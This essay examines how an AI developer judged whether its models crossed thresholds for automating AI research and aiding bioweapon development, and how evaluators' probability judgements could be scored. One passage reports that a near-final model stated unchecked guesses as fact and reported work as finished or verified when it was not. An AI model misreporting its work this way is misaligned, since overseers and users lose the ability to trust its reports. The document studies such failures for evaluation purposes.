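By June, Anthropic no longer included the warning about confidence. It made a new judgement for Mythos 5, because the model was more capable than any earlier one, and again found that the threshold had not been crossed. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on the index and Mythos Preview scored 158.9, both above the older trend by a similar amount. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a single jump, after which progress continued at its usual pace. If AI had been speeding up its own development, Mythos 5 should have been further above the trend than Mythos Preview was.

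That reasoning is sound, but two months is a short time to see the difference. The index was 130 for a model from June 2024, so it rose by about 1.3 points a month up to April 2026. At that pace, Mythos 5 should have gained about 2.8 points, and at double the pace about 5.5. The actual gain of 2.4 fits the ordinary pace better, but each score has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the result is only about twice as likely at the ordinary pace as at double the pace. Someone who had put the chance of a doubling at 20% should have lowered it to about 11%.

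Mythos Preview also had little time to make a difference. Anthropic's staff got access to it on 24 February, 15 weeks before the release of Mythos 5.

The June verdict also changed what counted as normal. Anthropic called Mythos 5 "on-trend", meaning that it fit the old trend after that trend was shifted up by the size of Mythos Preview's jump. Shifting the trend once is reasonable if the jump had a separate cause, but a developer that shifts it after every jump will never conclude that progress is accelerating, however many jumps there are.

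Comparisons between models also depend on measuring both in the same way. Anthropic discovered that its language-model training test had been running on different types of processor, which affected the scores. It fixed the processor type and tested the recent models again. Mythos Preview's speed-up rose from 42 times to 61, while Opus 4.6's hardly changed. Mythos 5 scored 70, which is 64% better than Mythos Preview's old result but only 14% better than its new one. Without the repeat, Mythos 5 would have looked like a much bigger advance than it was. (The April system card had printed 52 for Mythos Preview, which matches neither figure.)

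Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version of Mythos 5 for evidence about whether it could replace researchers. In 41 of them the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. In one case, it reported that a software release was healthy after checking for only one type of error, then underestimated the number of errors by a factor of 20.

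These mistakes are good evidence that the model could not replace a careful engineer. They are weaker evidence about the pace of research, because a model that makes such mistakes in 5% of its work could still save people a lot of time. Anthropic also did not publish a comparable count of its human researchers' mistakes.

### The biological verdict becomes a close call

To judge Mythos Preview's biological abilities, Anthropic had more than a dozen experts rate how much the model would help someone develop a catastrophic weapon, from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic had decided beforehand that if at least a third of them gave a 4, it would treat this as a meaningful sign that the model might have crossed the higher threshold. The median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

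For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported stronger signs. The most important came from an exercise in which six teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

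Anthropic took this as a sign that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That conclusion is tentative because there were only six teams. If the two groups were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance, so the result doesn't show that the generalists were better. The result would be less likely if the specialists still had a large advantage. But all six teams used the model, so the exercise can't show how large that advantage would have been without it.

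However, experts found that Mythos 5 rarely had genuinely new ideas and tended to pursue flawed plans instead of challenging them. In a separate trial on weapons, every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test results because AI often does worse in real work than in tests. The laboratory trial with novices supports that adjustment, but a developer could use the same argument to dismiss almost any worrying score. Developers should therefore decide the size of the adjustment before they see the results.

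Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the threshold but had not crossed it. It still gave the public version, Fable 5, new safeguards that pass many biology requests to a weaker model. This is sensible when the judgement is close, because safeguards may be worth the inconvenience even if the chance of a crossing is well below 50%. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic later updated the safeguards to catch fewer harmless requests, which reduces that inconvenience.

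### A verdict that depends on the previous one

In July, Anthropic ran no expert panels or human trials to test Opus 5's biological abilities, because it believed the model was no more capable than Mythos 5. Yet Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several of the automated tests. Anthropic's argument that Opus 5 was weaker relied partly on a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, because it got stuck checking its own work.

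Comparing one run with two provides little evidence, although the difference was large and Anthropic had seen similar behaviour elsewhere. Better instructions or software might also remove the weakness, in which case it would be a failure of capability elicitation rather than a lack of ability.

Even if Opus 5 was the weaker model, the comparison could only carry over whatever confidence Anthropic had in its verdict on Mythos 5. Suppose it gave Mythos 5 a 30% chance of having crossed the threshold. If Opus 5 is certainly weaker, its chance is at most 30%. If there is a 15% chance that Opus 5 is actually stronger, and in that case a 50% chance that it has crossed, the limit rises to 33%:

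0.85 × 30% + 0.15 × 50% = 33%

The true figure could be well below this limit if Opus 5 is much weaker. But Anthropic expressed no doubt about its July verdict on Opus 5, only six weeks after calling the verdict on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than earlier ones. A reader who saw only the July verdict would think the question had become easier.

If a developer clears each model because it is only slightly better than the last, small improvements can add up until a model crosses the threshold, even though no single improvement looked important. Anthropic avoided this in June by judging Mythos 5 directly. Developers should do the same whenever a new model matches the old one on most tests, because the old verdict then leaves no margin for error.

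### How a new definition breaks the series

The verdicts on automated research are all "not crossed", but the question changed partway through the series. Up to Opus 4.6 it was about replacing an entry-level researcher, and from Mythos Preview on it was about replacing the whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress.

A model that could replace every junior researcher but no senior ones would cross the old threshold but probably not the new one. A model could also cross only the new threshold, by doubling the pace without fully replacing anyone. Anthropic considers this unlikely unless the model has very broad abilities, so the new threshold is harder to reach for most models.

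Moving to a harder threshold can hide a rising risk. Imagine an evaluator who gives these probabilities:

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 15% | 5% |
| Later model | 25% | 10% |

The probability has risen under both definitions. But if the developer reports the earlier model under the old definition and the later model under the new one, readers will see a fall from 15% to 10%.

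The change made the threshold harder to reach, which should have made Anthropic more confident that its model was below it. Its confidence fell in April anyway, so the evidence had probably weakened by more than Anthropic's wording suggests.

The staff survey for Mythos Preview linked the definitions because it still asked about entry-level researchers. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were not close to replacing its researchers, "especially relatively senior ones". That doesn't establish whether either model could do a junior researcher's job.

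The biological threshold changed too. Under the April wording, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped expert-backed teams to create and use new weapons. Anthropic admitted that, read very literally, this already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, since they made such teams more productive. Anthropic had been applying a stricter test, roughly whether the model was as useful as constant access to a world-leading expert, and planned to reword the threshold to match.

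By June, the threshold required a model to stand in for scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 fell short of this, but that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The second finding would have been hard to reconcile with a verdict of "not crossed" under the April wording.

Anthropic had announced the problem and its intended meaning two months before the rewording, so the change wasn't necessarily a way to avoid an unwelcome verdict. But because the wording changed, we can't tell from the April and June verdicts alone how much the biological risk changed.

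The burden of proof also shifted. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened Opus 4's safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the lower biological threshold, although it had not determined that the model had done so. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds out and gives its overall judgement instead. By the May 2025 standard, Anthropic probably could not have ruled out a threshold for a model "near the border".

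When a developer changes the definition of a threshold, it can make its old and new judgements comparable by judging at least one model under both definitions and publishing both probabilities. If it keeps the old test results, it can also apply the new definition to earlier models.

### What METR concluded

METR's assessments provide an outside comparison for judgements about automated research. METR objected to the survey but agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low.

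In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Anthropic quotes METR's conclusion that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" on leading projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability with these tasks, and wanted more time, tests and information to make a more confident assessment.

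Anthropic correctly considered METR's conclusion consistent with its own verdict. But that conclusion was about full automation and left open whether AI might double the pace of research. METR had also relied on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic, so the two assessments were not fully independent.

METR tested Mythos 5.1 too, and Anthropic reported that the findings were consistent with a low risk. METR's later investigation inside the company put the rate of progress close to a doubling. METR had far better access for that investigation, but Anthropic's models had also improved. The published results don't show whether METR would have reached a similar figure in June with the same access.

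### Two readings of the record

The favourable interpretation is that Anthropic became less confident because its tests were becoming less informative, as a calibrated judge should. A less favourable interpretation is that Anthropic kept the same conclusion and replaced the evidence whenever it no longer supported that conclusion.

Experts can give the same verdict on each new model and still be well calibrated. Suppose each new model has a 10% chance of being the first to cross a fixed threshold, and all later models cross it too. Every model gets a reassuring test result, but these results become less informative over time.

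| Model | How many times more probable the result is below the threshold than above it | Probability of a crossing after the test |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 0.6% |
| Second | 5 | 2.3% |
| Third | 2 | 6.4% |
| Fourth | 1.25 | 13% |
| Fifth | 1 | 22% |

Someone who reports only the more likely answer will say "not crossed" five times and be justified each time. But at the third model, the probability that the threshold has been crossed passes the 5% cut-off from the earlier safeguards example. The verdict can therefore stay the same even when the probability has risen enough that the developer should already have changed its decisions.

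Counting the correct verdicts so far can't distinguish the two readings either. If each model is more capable than the last and the threshold stays fixed, "not crossed" is correct for every model until one crosses, and wrong from then on. An evaluator who always says "not crossed" will therefore have a perfect record until the crossing. Several correct verdicts in a row are very weak evidence that an evaluator would notice one.

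The biological verdicts fit the favourable reading fairly well. Anthropic volunteered that Mythos 5 was near the border, published the evidence against its own conclusion and added safeguards. In September, it also revised a reassuring finding, raising its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low". The firm verdict on Opus 5 is the main exception.

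The verdicts on automated research are harder to defend. Anthropic openly lowered its confidence in April, but it dropped the warning in June based on a trend that could barely distinguish ordinary from doubled progress. The main evidence since then has been its staff's experience, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic may still have been right each time. Examples of serious mistakes in daily work are some evidence, but they don't explain why its confidence should have recovered.

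### Evidence that would separate them

The most useful evidence would be the probabilities that Anthropic's evaluators privately held for each model, if they recorded any. On the favourable reading, their probability that the automated-research threshold had been crossed should have risen in April, fallen slightly in June and risen again before November. If it instead stayed near zero until the company declared the threshold met, that would suggest that the evidence about each model had little influence on the verdict.

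For future models, Anthropic could state in advance what result would change its mind. After testing Mythos 5, it explained that a larger departure from the trend would have indicated acceleration, but readers don't know how large. Setting a specific index score before the next model's results arrive would make the judgement testable. So would a limit on how often the company may attribute a jump to human research before it counts such jumps as acceleration.

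The company could run another check without waiting for a new model. Someone outside the evaluation team could prepare several files of test results and staff reports, some from real models and some describing an invented model that had clearly crossed the threshold. The evaluators would judge them all without knowing which were real. If they explained away the invented model's results with the same arguments they had used for real models, the company would know that its method could not detect a crossing.

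## Scoring judgements when the truth is seldom known

Once someone learns whether a model had crossed a threshold, it is easy to score the judgement. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the usual method for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. If the outcome is 1 for a model that had crossed and 0 for one that had not:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

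Lower scores are better. An evaluator who says 80% scores 0.04 if the model had crossed and 0.64 if it had not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. (Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large.)

Evaluators get the best score they can expect by stating what they really believe. If someone believes q and states p, their expected score is:

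q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

An evaluator who believes a 70% probability has an expected squared error of 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.25 if they report 90% and 0.30 if they report certainty, where lower is better. Brier's forecasters were still poorly calibrated. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained only half the time when they had put the chance at 80% or more.

### Splitting the score

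Suppose three evaluators judge the same 20 models, ten of which have crossed the threshold. Asha gives ten models a 90% chance of having crossed, and seven of them have. She gives the other ten a 10% chance, and three of them have. Ben gives ten models a 60% chance, and nine of them have crossed. He gives the other ten a 40% chance, and one of them has. Chloe gives every model a 50% chance.

In 1973 Allan Murphy, who later studied the well-calibrated weather forecasters, showed how to split a Brier score into three parts:

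Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base uncertainty

To calculate them, group the judgements by stated probability:

- Miscalibration is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the share of models in that group that had crossed.
- Discrimination is the average squared difference between each group's share and the overall share.
- Base uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself, here 0.5 × 0.5. It depends on the models and not on the evaluator.

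| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Asha can partly tell the models apart, but her overconfidence cancels the benefit, so she scores no better than Chloe. Ben is the most useful of the three, although he is the worst calibrated.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to see this. It replaces each stated probability with the share of models in its group that had crossed the threshold, then scores the judgements again. Asha's 90% becomes 70%, her 10% becomes 30%, and her score improves from 0.25 to 0.21. The 0.04 improvement is her miscalibration. Ben's score would improve from 0.18 to 0.09. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that a statistical correction can always repair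 calibration but can't improve discrimination. A developer should therefore prefer Ben, provided his habits stay the same and there are enough of his past judgements to work out the correction.

Twenty judgements are probably not enough. Even a perfectly calibrated evaluator will seldom be right about exactly nine models out of ten, so luck alone produces some apparent miscalibration. Luck inflates discrimination in the same way. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) describes a partial correction, which reduces Asha's miscalibration from 0.04 to about 0.017, so more than half of her apparent miscalibration could be due to chance.

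### How many settled cases it takes

Asha gave each of ten models a 90% chance of having crossed the capability threshold, and seven had. A calibrated evaluator would do that badly or worse about one time in 14. A developer needs more cases to find out whether she is overconfident or unlucky.

Suppose that her 90% judgements really come true 70% of the time. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a calibrated evaluator. It is looking only for overconfidence, and the cases are independent. A standard formula, which an Indian veterinary institute sets out in NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, then gives the number of cases:

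n = [1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.9 − 0.7)² ≈ 19.3

That rounds up to 20 cases. But the formula is approximate, and NIVEDI advises using an exact method if either outcome is expected fewer than about five times. A calibrated evaluator should be wrong only twice in 20 cases, so the developer needs the exact method, which gives 25 cases. The developer would conclude that Asha is overconfident if 19 or fewer of the 25 models had crossed the threshold. This rule would detect her overconfidence 81% of the time and wrongly flag a calibrated evaluator 3% of the time.

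A test on ten cases would reveal the same fault only 35% of the time, so passing it is weak evidence of good calibration. Simulations in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) also show that a calibration test can miss miscalibrated forecasters when samples are small. Smaller faults take many more cases to detect, and the approximate formula gives about 70 for telling a true rate of 80% from a stated 90%.

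An evaluator who makes 18 threshold judgements a year might give a probability of 90% in six of them. Collecting 25 judgements at 90% would take over four years, even if someone established the truth every time. By then the evaluator's methods, the models and probably the threshold would have changed.

### Disputed outcomes and harm that never happens

Vague definitions make the score uncertain, especially for confident judgements. Suppose two people check Asha's 20 cases and disagree about whether four of the models to which she gave 90% had crossed the threshold, because they interpret "many hardened systems" differently. Each of those judgements scores 0.01 if the model had crossed and 0.81 if it had not. The four disputes can therefore change her average by 0.16, which is more than twice the difference between her score and Ben's.

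Safeguards cause a different problem because they can prevent the harm that would have confirmed a "crossed" verdict. Suppose a perfectly calibrated evaluator gives 20 models an 80% probability of being over the threshold and another 20 models a 10% probability. The developer adds safeguards only to the first group. Without safeguards, a model over the threshold has a 25% chance of causing a visible incident within a year. Safeguards prevent nine in ten of these incidents, and models below the threshold cause none.

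| | Judged 80%, with safeguards | Judged 10%, without |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 20 | 20 |
| Had crossed | 16 | 2 |
| Expected incidents if none had safeguards | 4 | 0.5 |
| Expected incidents in practice | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Someone who counted incidents would conclude that the two groups were about equally dangerous and that the evaluator could not tell them apart. An evaluator who gave every model a 2% chance of an incident would look almost perfectly calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions which influence events can match the outcomes perfectly yet explain none of the differences between them. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had already argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false.

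One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the developer might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses the example of predicting Covid-19 cases. If a forecast of many cases leads a government to impose restrictions, the restrictions may make the forecast wrong. Separate forecasts of cases with and without restrictions can be right whatever the government does, as long as the forecasts affect cases only through that choice. An evaluator could similarly state the chance of a serious incident within a year if the developer releases the model with safeguards, and the chance if it releases it without them.

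Only the forecast for the action the developer takes can be scored. If the developer always adds safeguards to worrying models, it will never learn how accurate the evaluator was about releasing such models without them. Statisticians sometimes work around this problem by giving extra weight to cases that received the treatment in question. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) uses such weights to check risk predictions against what would have happened under a given treatment. This method requires some comparable cases in which people chose differently, and no responsible developer would create them by releasing dangerous models without safeguards.

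A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, even if safeguards prevent it from causing harm. A developer can test the model without its safeguards in a laboratory, and so can check a "crossed" verdict without waiting for an attack.

### A check that needs no outcomes

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, found a way to check a judge using only the judge's own probabilities. They compare two quantities for each series of judgements about the same question:

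movement = sum of (new probability − old probability)²

fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) at the start − p(1 − p) at the end

Uncertainty, p(1 − p), is highest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. For a calibrated judge, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. On average, then, people who keep changing their minds should become surer, and they should not become much surer without changing their minds along the way.

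The proof takes one line. If a judge moves from p to r, then:

(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r)

A calibrated judge can't foresee the direction of the next revision, so the expected value of r is p and the right-hand side averages zero. The hacking test from the first section provides a check. There the evaluator started at 30%, with a 25% chance of rising to 90% and a 75% chance of falling to 10%:

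expected movement = 0.25 × 0.60² + 0.75 × 0.20² = 0.12

expected fall in uncertainty = 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12

Now take two evaluators who each start at 20%:

| Successive probabilities | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10%, 5%, 2% | 0.0134 | 0.1404 |
| 20%, 50%, 30%, 60%, 95% | 0.3425 | 0.1125 |

In the quiet series, the movement is 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.03², and the fall in uncertainty is more than ten times that. In the restless series, the movement is about three times the fall in uncertainty.

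Neither series shows that its evaluator is miscalibrated. Suppose a calibrated evaluator starts at 20% and runs three tests, each of which either reveals the dangerous ability beyond doubt or slightly lowers the probability of a crossing. The evaluator would go through 20%, 10%, 5% and 2% about 82% of the time (0.80/0.98). In the other 18% of cases, a test would reveal the ability and the probability would jump to 100%. These jumps are large enough that average movement and average reduction in uncertainty are equal over all cases, at 0.144 each.

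A developer therefore has to look at many models. A calibrated evaluator facing such tests has about a one in eight chance of producing the quiet series ten times in a row, and a less than 2% chance of producing it 20 times in a row. An evaluator who does produce it 20 times in a row has become nearly certain about all 20 models without any of the surprises that genuine evidence should sometimes bring.

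This pattern is typical of a judge who only grows more confident. The 2019 working paper by Augenblick and Rabin models such a judge as overweighting their existing beliefs. If this bias is strong, the judge will in the long run move less than a calibrated judge but end up more certain. Judges who underweight new evidence also move too little for the certainty they gain, but they end up less certain than they should be. A developer that finds too little movement should check whether most of the series end near 0% or 100%, or stay in between.

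### What the movement test can miss

The test needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin suggest applying their main version only when total movement over all series is at least 3. A question that starts at 20% and eventually gets a definite answer produces an average movement of 0.16, so the developer would need about 19 such questions. In their simulations, the test detected a moderate tendency to favour existing beliefs 38% of the time with 10 series and 76% of the time with 30. It detected moderate under-reaction to evidence less often, 13% of the time with 10 series and 25% with 30.

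The test can't detect every fault, either. Someone who always says 30% passes both this test and the first section's check on average revisions. An evaluator who starts every model at 50% and always moves to 75% also passes this test, because the difference is zero for any step from 50%, but averaging the revisions would expose the fault. A developer should therefore run both checks, though neither will detect someone who reasons well about the wrong question.

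Opposite mistakes can also cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An evaluator with both habits could pass on average. Separate calculations for minor and major tests might reveal the problem, if there are enough of each.

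Random error adds movement without adding information. If an evaluator's answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, each revision gains an extra 0.005 of movement on average. Three revisions gain 0.015, more than all the movement in the quiet series. Random error can therefore hide the fault that a developer most wants to find. The developer can estimate this extra movement by having evaluators judge some old files twice, and then subtract it.

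Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) made such a correction in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, where they tested five language models on choosing chemistry and biology experiments. The models still changed their beliefs too much in response to new data. Earlier research that the paper cites found, by contrast, that when models kept reasoning about a question without new data, their beliefs drifted back towards where they had started. A developer that uses models as judges should therefore check separately how their judgements change when they are asked again and when they are given new test results.

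People may also tend to move too much. Augenblick and Rabin analysed 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 volunteers in the same forecasting tournament that Moore and colleagues studied. Their movement was 20% greater than their fall in uncertainty. Among volunteers who made an above-average number of forecasts, those who moved too much in the first half of a year generally did so in the second half too (a correlation of 0.71). Moving too much therefore seems to be a personal habit, so telling people about it might help. A developer also shouldn't assume that its evaluators move too little just because they sound confident.

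### Questions that settle sooner

A developer can score its evaluators on related questions that will have answers within weeks. The most useful questions closely resemble the one about the threshold. For example, before an outside laboratory tries to repeat a break-in, evaluators could estimate the chance that the laboratory will succeed within a month. Such questions are better than ones about the next benchmark score because they test whether evaluators know how well a result holds up under different conditions.

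The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of question. Siegert found that forecasts of European summer temperatures showed 45% less skill against a rule based on the previous year's temperature than against the long-term average. AI models' scores have a strong upward trend, so the fair baseline is a forecast that the trend will continue.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament suggests that good scores on these questions don't prove an evaluator judges thresholds well. Poor scores are probably more informative, since someone who can't predict whether a break-in will work again is unlikely to be good at judging what it means.

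### Later and stronger tests

A developer can score old judgements against a later test of the same model, using the new result as a stand-in for the truth. Six months after a judgement, the developer might have better software to put around the model, more time, and a record of what users did with it.

If the later test still misses some models that have crossed the threshold, that answer will be biased towards showing overestimation. Suppose the test detects 80% of the models that have crossed and never raises a false alarm. Of 20 models to which a calibrated evaluator gave a 50% probability, ten had crossed, but the test finds only eight, or 40%. The evaluator therefore appears to have overestimated by 10 percentage points. Dividing the observed share by 0.8 corrects this, but someone has to estimate the 80%, which is as difficult as estimating how often any other test misses a dangerous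 model.

To avoid one-sided checking, the developer should retest a random selection of models, including some that it confidently cleared. A different team should run the retest, because the original evaluators have a reputation to protect and may repeat their own mistakes.

### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's Classical Model uses seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't, to decide how much each expert's opinion should count. For AI evaluators, a seed question might ask how many of 200 private hacking tasks an older model solved.

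For each seed question, an expert gives three numbers: a low one that the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one with equal chances either way, and a high one that it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, a calibrated expert should find about one answer below the low number, nine between the low and middle numbers, nine between the middle and high numbers, and one above the high number. As Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, explains, the method measures the mismatch with:

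T = 2N × sum of s × ln(s/p)

N is the number of questions, s is the share of answers that fell in each range, and p is the share that should have (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a mismatch between s and p at least this large by chance. An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a second score, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

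| Answers in the four ranges | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12.4 | 0.006 |

An expert whose ranges miss eight of the true answers gets about a hundredth of the calibration score of an expert whose ranges miss four. Even if the overconfident expert's narrow ranges scored twice as high for informativeness, the other expert would still get about 50 times the weight.

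Some such screening seems necessary. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate, and that weighting experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 44 of 45 earlier studies.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison of those 45 studies favoured Cooke's method because it scored the results with the same formula and seed questions that had set the weights. A fairer check sets the weights using some of the seed questions and scores the panel on the others. Cooke's colleagues have since run such checks, and equal weights usually still did worse, but by a smaller margin. However, doing well on the remaining seed questions doesn't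 guarantee accuracy on the question that nobody can answer.

Critics also argue that the calibration score, unlike the Brier score, doesn't always reward experts for stating what they believe, and that the weights depend heavily on which seed questions the organiser picks. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe thought that ten questions were too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. They put the number of judgements needed to detect a 0.1 difference in calibration at 1,546, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020).

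Calleo adds the objection that seed questions often share a cause, so one surprise can make every expert look miscalibrated at once. This objection applies especially well to AI. In simulations with related questions, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions provides more information than about 15 independent ones.

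The AI questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament were probably related in this way. A developer should spread its seed questions across different years, abilities and kinds of evidence, and include some about how tests fail.

Cooke's weights may be most useful for limiting the influence of a panel's worst members. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied them to panels of language models. Simple averages and majority votes did well when all the models were good, and the weights had a clearer advantage when some models were unreliable. With only 10 or 20 seed questions, a developer could reasonably leave out evaluators who do very badly and weight the rest equally.

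### A record sheet

An evaluator can start collecting the material for all these checks straight away. The sheet below is for Larch, an invented model, and a threshold for breaking into hardened systems without human help. At the top, the evaluator copies the definition and its date, then writes down what will settle the question:

- Larch counts as having crossed if an outside team sees it break into three hardened systems without hints by the end of the year.
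- It counts as not having crossed if two outside teams, each with its own software and 20 working days, fail to achieve this.
- Otherwise the case stays open, and nobody scores it.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Benchmarks slightly above the last model's | Failed to exploit 20 new flaws | Broke into one hardened system | Failed on another hardened system |
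| Probability of a crossing | 20% | 8% | 51% | 22% |
| Reason for change | First entry | Most models over the threshold would have succeeded | Few models below it would have succeeded | Most models over the threshold would have succeeded |
| Possible shared error | Standard software | Standard software | None known: second team built its own software | 48-hour limit in both break-in tests |
| Next test | 20 new flaws | One hardened system, with the second team's software | Another hardened system | Outside retest in September |
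| Chance of success | 22% | 9% | 43% | 22% |
| Probability of a crossing after success | 64% | 51% | 89% | 82% |
| Probability of a crossing after failure | 8% | 4% | 22% | 6% |

The evaluator fills in the last four rows before the next test begins. In week 1, the evaluator put the probability of a crossing at 20%, and thought that a model over the threshold would succeed on the new flaws 70% of the time and one below it 10% of the time. The chance of success was 22% (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1). Success would raise the probability of a crossing to 64% (0.14/0.22), and failure would lower it to 8% (0.06/0.78). A colleague outside the team should keep a dated copy of each column so that nobody can change it unnoticed.

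Nobody knows yet whether Larch has crossed the threshold, but three of the evaluator's predictions about tests can already be scored. They score 0.05, 0.83 and 0.18, an average of 0.35, which is worse than saying 50% each time. The poor average is due almost entirely to the 9% chance the evaluator gave the second team. Three results are too few to judge the evaluator, but the second is a reason to ask whether the evaluator trusted the standard software too much.

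The movement so far is 0.28, while uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.16 to 0.17. The evaluator has changed their mind a lot and is no surer than at the start. This can easily happen to a calibrated evaluator on a single model, so the figures go into a running total.

At 18 sheets a year, an evaluator would collect 54 scored predictions about tests in a year, even if none of the threshold judgements were ever settled. The movement test would take slightly longer than a year. If every series started at 20%, the expected movement over 18 sheets would be at most 2.9, just below the 3 that Augenblick and Rabin recommend.
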